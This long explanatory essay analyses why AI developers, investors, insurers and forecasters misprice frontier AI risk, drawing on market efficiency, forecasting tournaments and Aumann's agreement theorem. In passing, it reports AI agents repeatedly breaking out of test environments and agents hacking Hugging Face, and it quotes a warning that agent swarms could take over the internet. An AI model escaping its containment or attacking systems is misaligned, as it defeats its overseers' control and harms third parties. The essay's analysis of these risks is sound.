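# Why AI developers, investors and evaluators misprice frontier risks despite shared information

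## What it means to misprice a risk that is public knowledge

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Frontier risk is the chance that these systems will cause severe, large-scale harm through misuse, loss of control or failure. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies publish a good deal about the dangers of their products in system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), accounts of incidents and, when they sell shares, the risk disclosures that securities law requires. Investors, insurers, outside testers and forecasters can all obtain the same documents, yet they weigh the risk very differently when they act.

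A party misprices a risk when it gives the risk too much or too little weight relative to the evidence or the full harm to society. A party that overestimates a danger, for example, may spend too much on it. Information counts as shared if every party can obtain it, even if some have not read it or interpret it differently.

### How a risk gets a price

The usual starting point is the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, gives the annual chance of a house fire as about 1 in 300. If an average fire does $60,000 of damage, the expected loss is $200 a year, and an insurer that charges somewhat more than that will cover its claims and expenses. The insurer can trust the 1 in 300 because it comes from long runs of data. The record is far thinner for risks that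 could cause human extinction, and estimates come from sparse evidence, models and expert judgment.

Much of frontier risk is tail risk, meaning a low probability of a very large loss. Expected loss is a less complete guide to such risks. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected loss of $100,000. But a mid-sized firm could absorb the smaller loss, while hardly any institution could absorb the larger one, so a cautious party would pay well over $100,000 to be rid of the second risk. The tiny probability is also much harder to estimate, and if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the expected loss.

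Few parties write this multiplication down for AI, so an observer has to infer their price for the risk from what they do. The evidence is in a different place for each kind of party.

| Party | Where its price for the risk appears | What would count as getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Safety budget; decisions to release, delay or withhold a model | Spending or waiting less, or more, than the expected loss to everyone would justify |
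| Investor | The price paid for shares or bonds | Ignoring or exaggerating the losses that would reach the owners |
| Insurer | Premiums, coverage limits, exclusions | Premiums far below or far above claims over many policies; refusing cover that would pay its way |
| Evaluator (anyone who tests AI systems and reports how dangerous they are) | The verdict on a model | Clearing a model that is dangerous, or failing one that is safe |
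| Forecaster | A stated probability | Events that happen much more or less often than stated |

Real figures are hard to fit into this scheme. About 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research during a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That share is part of a developer's price, though it leaves out staff and any delay to products. Investors valued the company at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering price was $83 a share, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives a first-day close of just over $97. These market prices combine hopes for revenue, doubts about the cost of infrastructure, and any discount shareholders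 apply for catastrophe. The investor worries reported in The Korea Times were about spending, debt and returns.

An insurer may price a risk by refusing to cover it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for an AI insurance industry, estimates that private insurers can cover catastrophes of up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Private markets could hardly insure larger losses, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure.

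### Three routes to a wrong price

A party can misprice a publicly known risk because it holds a false belief about it. It can also misprice the risk while holding a true belief, either because it can leave the loss to somebody else or because it has no profitable way to act on what it believes. Only a false belief involves an error of judgment.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can release a model now or spend another year on safety work. Releasing now earns the developer an extra $20 billion, and we assume for simplicity that no one else benefits. Releasing now also carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company. The expected damage is $200 billion, ten times the gain, so the developer should wait.

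Managers who wrongly put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would release it even if the law made the company pay for all the damage, because they would expect a cost of only $2 billion.

Now suppose the managers believe the correct figure. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss, the private cost, is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The social cost, the expected loss to everyone, is still $200 billion. Early release leaves shareholders $10 billion better off on average and society $180 billion worse off, even though nobody has made a mistake in arithmetic or in reading the evidence.

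An outside investor may also know that the chance is 1 percent. The company's shares would be worth $100 each without a catastrophe and nothing after one, so they are worth $99. They trade at $100 because index funds, which buy by rule without forming a view about AI, have bid them up. The investor could sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, for an expected profit of $1 a share. But if fees and collateral cost $2 a share, the investor sensibly does nothing, and the price stays at $100.

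Economists have made versions of both points about AI. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), firms capture the private gains from frontier development but leave the costs of catastrophic risk out of their release and scaling decisions. The Australian Treasury lecture expresses the same gap as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the marginal social benefit of effort M spent on reducing the risk exceeds the marginal private benefit. A developer pays for its own safety research, but rivals, other countries and future generations share the benefit. On trading, the press release for Eugene Fama's shared Nobel Prize in economics mentions borrowing limits among the restrictions that stop "smart investors" from trading against a wrong price. According to *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which models AI share valuations, frictions severely limit the financial solutions to AI disaster risk.

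The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Better evidence can correct a false belief, but it would not have changed the decision of the well-informed managers. A tax or a liability rule might have changed it.

### Why public information should already be in the price

Financial economists assume by default that market prices already reflect public information. If traders notice a sign that a share will be worth more, they buy the share, which raises its price until there is no more profit to be made from that information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama efficient markets and the Nobel Prize* attributes this result to competition, fairly free entry and cheap information.

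*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" available information, and sorted tests of this efficient market hypothesis by the information they use. Weak-form tests use past prices, semi-strong tests use anything obviously public, and strong-form tests examine whether some people profit from private knowledge. System cards and share prospectuses are public, so the semi-strong form is the relevant one for frontier risk. Fama found no important evidence against it at the time.

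The stock market's reaction to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, shows how well this can work for a difficult technical question. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, traced the shares of the four main shuttle contractors through that day. All four fell at first. Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets, and sell orders for its shares were so heavy that the exchange halted trading in them. By the close they had lost almost 12 percent, compared with roughly 2 to 3 percent for the other three companies. A presidential commission took until June to conclude that the seals in its boosters had failed. Morton Thiokol's market value fell by about $200 million that day, which was close to a rough estimate of what the accident eventually cost the company. Analysts at several brokerages had called the fall an overreaction.

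NASA and Morton Thiokol had known of trouble with the seals for at least a year, but Thiokol's share price had not fallen before the launch. Semi-strong efficiency did not require a fall, because the knowledge was not public. The market's success came after the accident, and it involved an ordinary corporate loss that traders could profit from within hours.

Fama listed three conditions that would guarantee an efficient market: no trading costs, free information for everyone and agreement on what the information implies. Real markets fall short on all three, but he did not think they were necessary. Disagreement does not prove a market inefficient unless some investors can consistently make better evaluations of the evidence than those reflected in market prices. Expert disagreement about AI catastrophe therefore does not, by itself, show whether shares are mispriced.

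A sequel, Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), set out a weaker and more realistic version, in which prices reflect information only up to the point where acting on it stops paying. A market can be efficient in this sense and still misprice a risk. The invented share at $100 is efficiently priced because correcting the $1 error would cost $2, even though the price leaves out a risk that informed traders know about.

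In the sequel, Fama also stressed the joint-hypothesis problem, which is that nobody can test whether a market is efficient without also assuming a model of what the right price would have been. A $2 trillion valuation fits a company that would be worth $2.02 trillion if catastrophe were impossible and has a 1 percent chance of becoming worthless. It fits equally well a company that would be worth $2.5 trillion if catastrophe were impossible and has a 20 percent chance of becoming worthless. Fama thought studies of how prices react to sudden events came closest to avoiding the problem, but they can't be done for a catastrophe that has not happened.

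Even the expected direction of the effect depends on the model. In *Hedging the Singularity*, AI shares carry a premium because they partly protect households against a future in which AI's owners take a larger share of consumption. Extinction risk reduces that premium because the futures with the most growth also have the highest risk of extinction.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, built daily measures of four kinds of AI-risk news from 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested whether shares more sensitive to each kind earned higher returns. Only misinformation news showed a reliable effect, which Shen linked to news about AI regulation. The lack of a reliable effect for malicious-use news doesn't establish that investors neglect misuse. Standard theory predicts no extra return for harms that strike single firms, because investors can spread that risk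 across many shares, and Shen expected misuse news to include many such harms.

Even with a better model, the hypothesis would cover only traded assets and the losses of their owners. A perfectly efficient price for the invented company would include the 1 percent chance that shareholders lose $1 trillion, but not the other $19 trillion in losses, which would fall on other people. Safety budgets and evaluators' verdicts are not traded, so no trader can profit by correcting them.

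### Four tests for mispricing

The most direct way to check for mispricing is to compare past forecasts with what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events given a 10 percent chance, about one in ten occurs. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions. Short-term AI forecasts provide these, but forecasts of catastrophe do not, and a forecaster who is accurate about next year's models may not be accurate about rare disasters.

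Another test compares the estimates of groups that have the same evidence, so it needs no outcomes. Suppose one group gives each of 100 events a 1 percent chance and another gives each a 20 percent chance. The first group expects about one event to happen and the second expects about twenty, so they cannot both be calibrated. Estimates of AI catastrophe differ by at least this much, with those cited in the Australian Treasury lecture ranging from zero to 20 percent or more. The comparison does not show which group is wrong, and some of the apparent conflict may come from differences in the questions' wording or time horizons.

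One advantage of comparing private cost with social cost is that the parties need not agree on a probability. In the invented example, shareholders bear one twentieth of the damage whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 1 in a million. The comparison does require estimates of the harm and of the benefits to others. For example, releasing a model earlier might speed up medical research for which the developer never gets paid, and that benefit would have to be weighed against the harm.

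Economists often measure the size of a harm using the value of a statistical life. If people will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the implied value is $10 million. The Australian Treasury lecture reports calculations of this kind by the economist Charles Jones. Some of them justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk even with no weight on future generations, and his baseline gives more than 8 percent. These figures depend on the assumed probability of catastrophe, which is disputed, so a benchmark for actual spending based on them is open to the same dispute.

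The remaining test compares what a party says with what it does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Two months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public with a prospectus that mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

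A developer may, without contradiction, sincerely fear a technology and build it anyway because it expects less careful rivals to do so otherwise. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a company believes. Companies that go public commonly disclose a long list of risks, as the share-offering specialist Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and their lawyers have good reason to list too many rather than too few. Reassuring statements deserve the same caution. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A decision to hold back a profitable model would be stronger evidence of how much weight the company gives the risk.

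### The case that current prices are about right

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. The simplest reading is that investors and developers who give the risk little weight have judged it well, and that people who give it a lot of weight are too pessimistic. Investors lose money when they are wrong, while survey respondents usually lose nothing. As the Challenger analysts show, experts who accuse a market of error may be wrong themselves. The Australian Treasury lecture suggests that official estimates of extinction risk may be too low because the evidence is so thin, but thin evidence can just as easily make them too high.

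People can interpret the same recent incidents differently. The Hindustan Times reports that since July 2026, agents built by leading laboratories have repeatedly broken out of test environments, and that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. Someone worried about loss of control will see precursors of something worse, while someone who thinks the fear is overdone can reply that several serious failures have now happened and the damage has been far short of catastrophic.

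The absence of an AI catastrophe so far supports lower risk estimates, but less than one might think. Suppose an observer considers it equally likely that the hazard rate, the probability of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before, is 5 percent or 0.1 percent. Three years without a catastrophe have an 86 percent chance under the higher rate and a 99.7 percent chance under the lower one. After those three years, the observer should still assign a 46 percent probability to the higher rate, and after ten, 38 percent. If the hazard rate rises as systems become more capable, the early years are even weaker evidence for low estimates.

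How much risk is acceptable depends on who bears the loss. In the invented example, early release is worth $20 billion and a catastrophe costs $20 trillion, so release makes sense for society if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1 percent. Shareholders can lose only $1 trillion, so for them release makes sense at any chance below 2 percent. If the true chance lies between the two, a company with accurate beliefs will still release too early.

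## How accurate forecasters have been about AI progress and AI harm

Forecasters state risks as probabilities, which anyone can check once the event has had time to happen. Much of the evidence on AI forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has surveyed experts and practiced forecasters since 2022. These experts and forecasters have usually underestimated what AI systems would soon be able to do. There is much less evidence on their forecasts of harm, but they expected AI to be more useful for dangerous work than it turned out to be in one laboratory trial.

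### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. According to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 80 of them were experts in fields related to these risks, and 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, the organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce agreed estimates.

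Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote up its main arguments. The institute gave prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Some forecasts ran to 2100, too far off to base prizes on the outcomes, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

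The medians below come from a summary the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. A catastrophe here means more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. Eighty-eight superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
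| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, and their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent, a wider gap than the eightfold one for 2100.

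Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The two groups disagreed mainly about what such systems would do to people. Only about 20 experts answered, so these ratios are rough.

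The experts who stayed in the study may have been more worried about AI than AI experts in general. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited figures from the full report. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

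Another reader noted that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would matter for estimates as low as 0.38 percent.

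Superforecasters treated AI risk as important even though they gave it a low probability. The institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, and both gave AI the largest share. They may have thought existing spending on AI risk was especially low.

### Forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including three about AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the scores that AI systems reached a probability of 9.3 percent on MATH (competition mathematics problems), 7.2 percent on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and 20.1 percent on QuALITY (questions about long texts). Experts had given them 21.4, 25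 and 43.5 percent.

Participants also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems performed at gold level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent probability, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. Across the four questions, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6 percent.

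How strongly these results favor the experts' view of AI progress depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. On each question, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios multiply, and the results favor the experts by a factor of about 65. But better language models led to all four outcomes. If the outcomes amount to one surprise, the results favor the experts by a factor of only about 2 to 4.

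Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts again missed by more. Because the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, their more accurate AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about the technology they study.

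Forecasters in later surveys also underestimated AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, who make precise forecasts about AI every month. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

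GPT-5.2 solved five problems, whereas the four leading models had previously solved one each. The jump is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, and the four models had together solved three different ones.

People who expected fast AI progress have predicted it more accurately. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people who had taken an online survey. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

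| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
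| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. The group had some advantages over the XPT participants, because they were forecasting only a year ahead and some of them answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 percent. People who expect fast progress will also look skillful in any year when progress is fast. Within the group, however, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

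Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey gave them an outdated revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even from a correct starting point, the growth rates many of them used would have given at most about $19 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Their forecasts of benchmark scores were more reliable than their forecasts of what those scores would lead to.

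### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Accuracy on the XPT questions that have resolved does not show which side to trust in the dispute over extinction. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy, which could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared individuals' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero.

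One cannot conclude that extinction is unlikely just because skilled forecasters think so, or that the AI experts are right about extinction just because they gave more weight to fast progress on benchmarks.

The two camps mostly made similar predictions about the near future, which helps to explain the lack of a correlation. Karger and colleagues found that people with strong concerns about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If a worried forecaster and a relaxed one both give an event in 2024 a 30 percent chance, they will get the same accuracy score whether or not it happens.

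The 38 questions were also a crude test of skill. Many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did better than a typical individual but still did not beat the trend rule. Such a test could easily have missed a real link between skill and views on risk, so the near-zero correlation does not rule one out.

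Even a strong correlation would have to be extrapolated a long way to reach 2100. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That lead is impressive, but it is only about eight months. Skill also does not always carry over to new kinds of questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialized AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In a test about a year earlier, however, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

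One result from the tournament favors the lower estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.088 percent for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. But Hadshar and the institute note that superforecasters scored higher than experts on this measure because they predicted other superforecasters better. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

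The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. The results will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction than less accurate forecasters.

### From capability to harm

A forecaster can underestimate what AI can do and still be right about the harm it will cause. A model's score on a virology test, for example, bears on only part of what must happen for its knowledge to contribute to an epidemic. Someone must want to cause an epidemic or be careless, get useful help from the model despite its safeguards, and succeed in the laboratory.

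*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey the institute published in July 2025, provides the clearest case of forecasters underestimating a dangerous capability. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

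The median respondent did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, forecasters had to say when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. After collecting the forecasts, the institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to compare AI with expert teams, and found that o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists. The forecasters therefore apparently had to predict how well the human teams would do as well as how fast AI would improve, and part of their error may have come from overestimating the virologists. The comparison shows that o3 could answer difficult questions about experiments, but not that it could help a beginner carry them out.

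In a later trial, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It randomly assigned them to two groups of roughly equal size. One had only the internet, and the other also had several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. About five people (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group completed all three, compared with about four (5.2 percent) in the group with AI.

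Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these results.

| Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

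In this trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help, and those who knew the laboratory work best were furthest off. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and it provides little evidence about models released since. It shows that a model's high score on a virology test does not guarantee that it will help novices with laboratory work.

The same respondents gave a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. By then, o3 had already crossed the threshold that the earlier panel said would raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign that crossing the threshold produced the fivefold increase. Either the earlier experts overestimated how much the test result would matter, or the later respondents had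 not taken it into account. After seeing the trial's results, 26 people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 did not change them, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

Whether forecasters appear to have underestimated AI's dangers can depend on how those dangers are measured. In Epoch AI's review, the median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, and the review concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. Judged against Active Site's trial of somewhat older models, however, they had expected too much danger.

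Safeguards can also keep advances in AI capability from causing more harm. In the earlier study, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent, close to the baseline. With such safeguards, forecasters who were badly wrong about capability could still be right about the number of deaths.

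### What experts forecast in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the LEAP panelists expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had the previous summer. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about this effect between April 20 and May 11, using a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

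In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement, assuming it happens, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To meet the institute's demanding definition of AGI, an AI system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

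The LEAP panel's median date of 2050 may partly reflect habit as well as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters have tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future. Researchers' median moved from 2061 in results published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey, which was 24 years away. The panel's median was also 24 years away. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it should eventually show whether their dates stay the same or move later.

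AI progress nearly overtook some of the panel's short-run forecasts while the survey was still open. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, less than three weeks into the survey, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

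In its next survey, from May 19 to June 10, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of one in three by that year. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

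In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than experts did, but here they gave the higher estimate. Their disagreement with experts is about tail risk, and they do not seem to regard AI as generally safe.

The institute asked panelists to consider a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, under different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

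| Median expert forecast of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these forecasts amount to a hazard rate of about 0.03 percent a year with slow progress and 0.14 percent with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe to AI. The 10 percent forecast for rapid progress is slightly below the 12 percent that XPT experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. This comparison does not support the idea that experts' estimates of catastrophe have risen with AI's test scores, though it does not show that experts have become less worried either, because the panels had different members.

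The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panelists also forecast large benefits if AI progress is rapid, including a 10-year rise in life expectancy.

Few of the harm forecasts will resolve soon, but those for losses from cyber-enabled crime can first be checked when the FBI publishes its 2026 total. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in such losses in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert on the panel expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the corresponding forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. However, the FBI's 2026 total will include much crime that did not involve AI.

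## Why people with the same evidence keep different estimates

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts exchanged arguments for four months and ended about as far apart as they began. Aumann's agreement theorem suggests that rational people who know one another's estimates should agree, but only under demanding conditions that debates about AI risk rarely meet.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

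A prior is the probability a person gives an event before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors must be equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have different evidence and never show it to each other.

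Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people initially consider every possible bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. The one who gets heads estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails estimates it at 1/3. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had made several tosses without knowing how many the other had made, one exchange might not be enough, and they would have to keep revising and reporting their estimates until the two matched.

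To prove this, let S be the set of situations that remain possible given everything that is common knowledge. One person's posterior, q₁, is common knowledge, so her private evidence must lead her to q₁ in every situation in S. Averaging over S then gives q₁ as the prior probability of the event given S. The same reasoning for the other person gives q₂. Because they share a prior, these two probabilities must be equal, so q₁ = q₂.

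Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 4 at random. Ana learns whether it is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4), while Ben learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of clue the other gets, and both estimate the chance that the number is 1 or 4. If the number is 1, Ana's estimate is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, yet the estimates differ. They can differ because Ben thinks the number might be 3, in which case Ana would not know his estimate. If Ana announces that she knows his estimate is 1/3, Ben can rule out 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well. The example has the same structure as one in Aumann's paper.

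Public information about AI is far from common knowledge. Anyone can download a system card, but an investor who has read one does not know which other investors have read it or what they concluded. The theorem also concerns estimates, and few companies or investors publish theirs. A prospectus may mention catastrophe without giving a probability, and a share price mixes beliefs about catastrophe with beliefs about revenue. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that obstacles to sharing data can also prevent honest estimates from becoming common knowledge.

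Forecasting tournaments come much closer to meeting this condition, because participants see one another's estimates and reasons. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". On this view, a superforecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 0.4 percent learns something important from an expert's estimate of 3 percent, even before hearing the expert's reasons.

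People who have the same evidence and still disagree may have started from different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who had always received the same information would have the same probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". But he also suggested that they may disagree because each thinks the other's reasoning is systematically biased.

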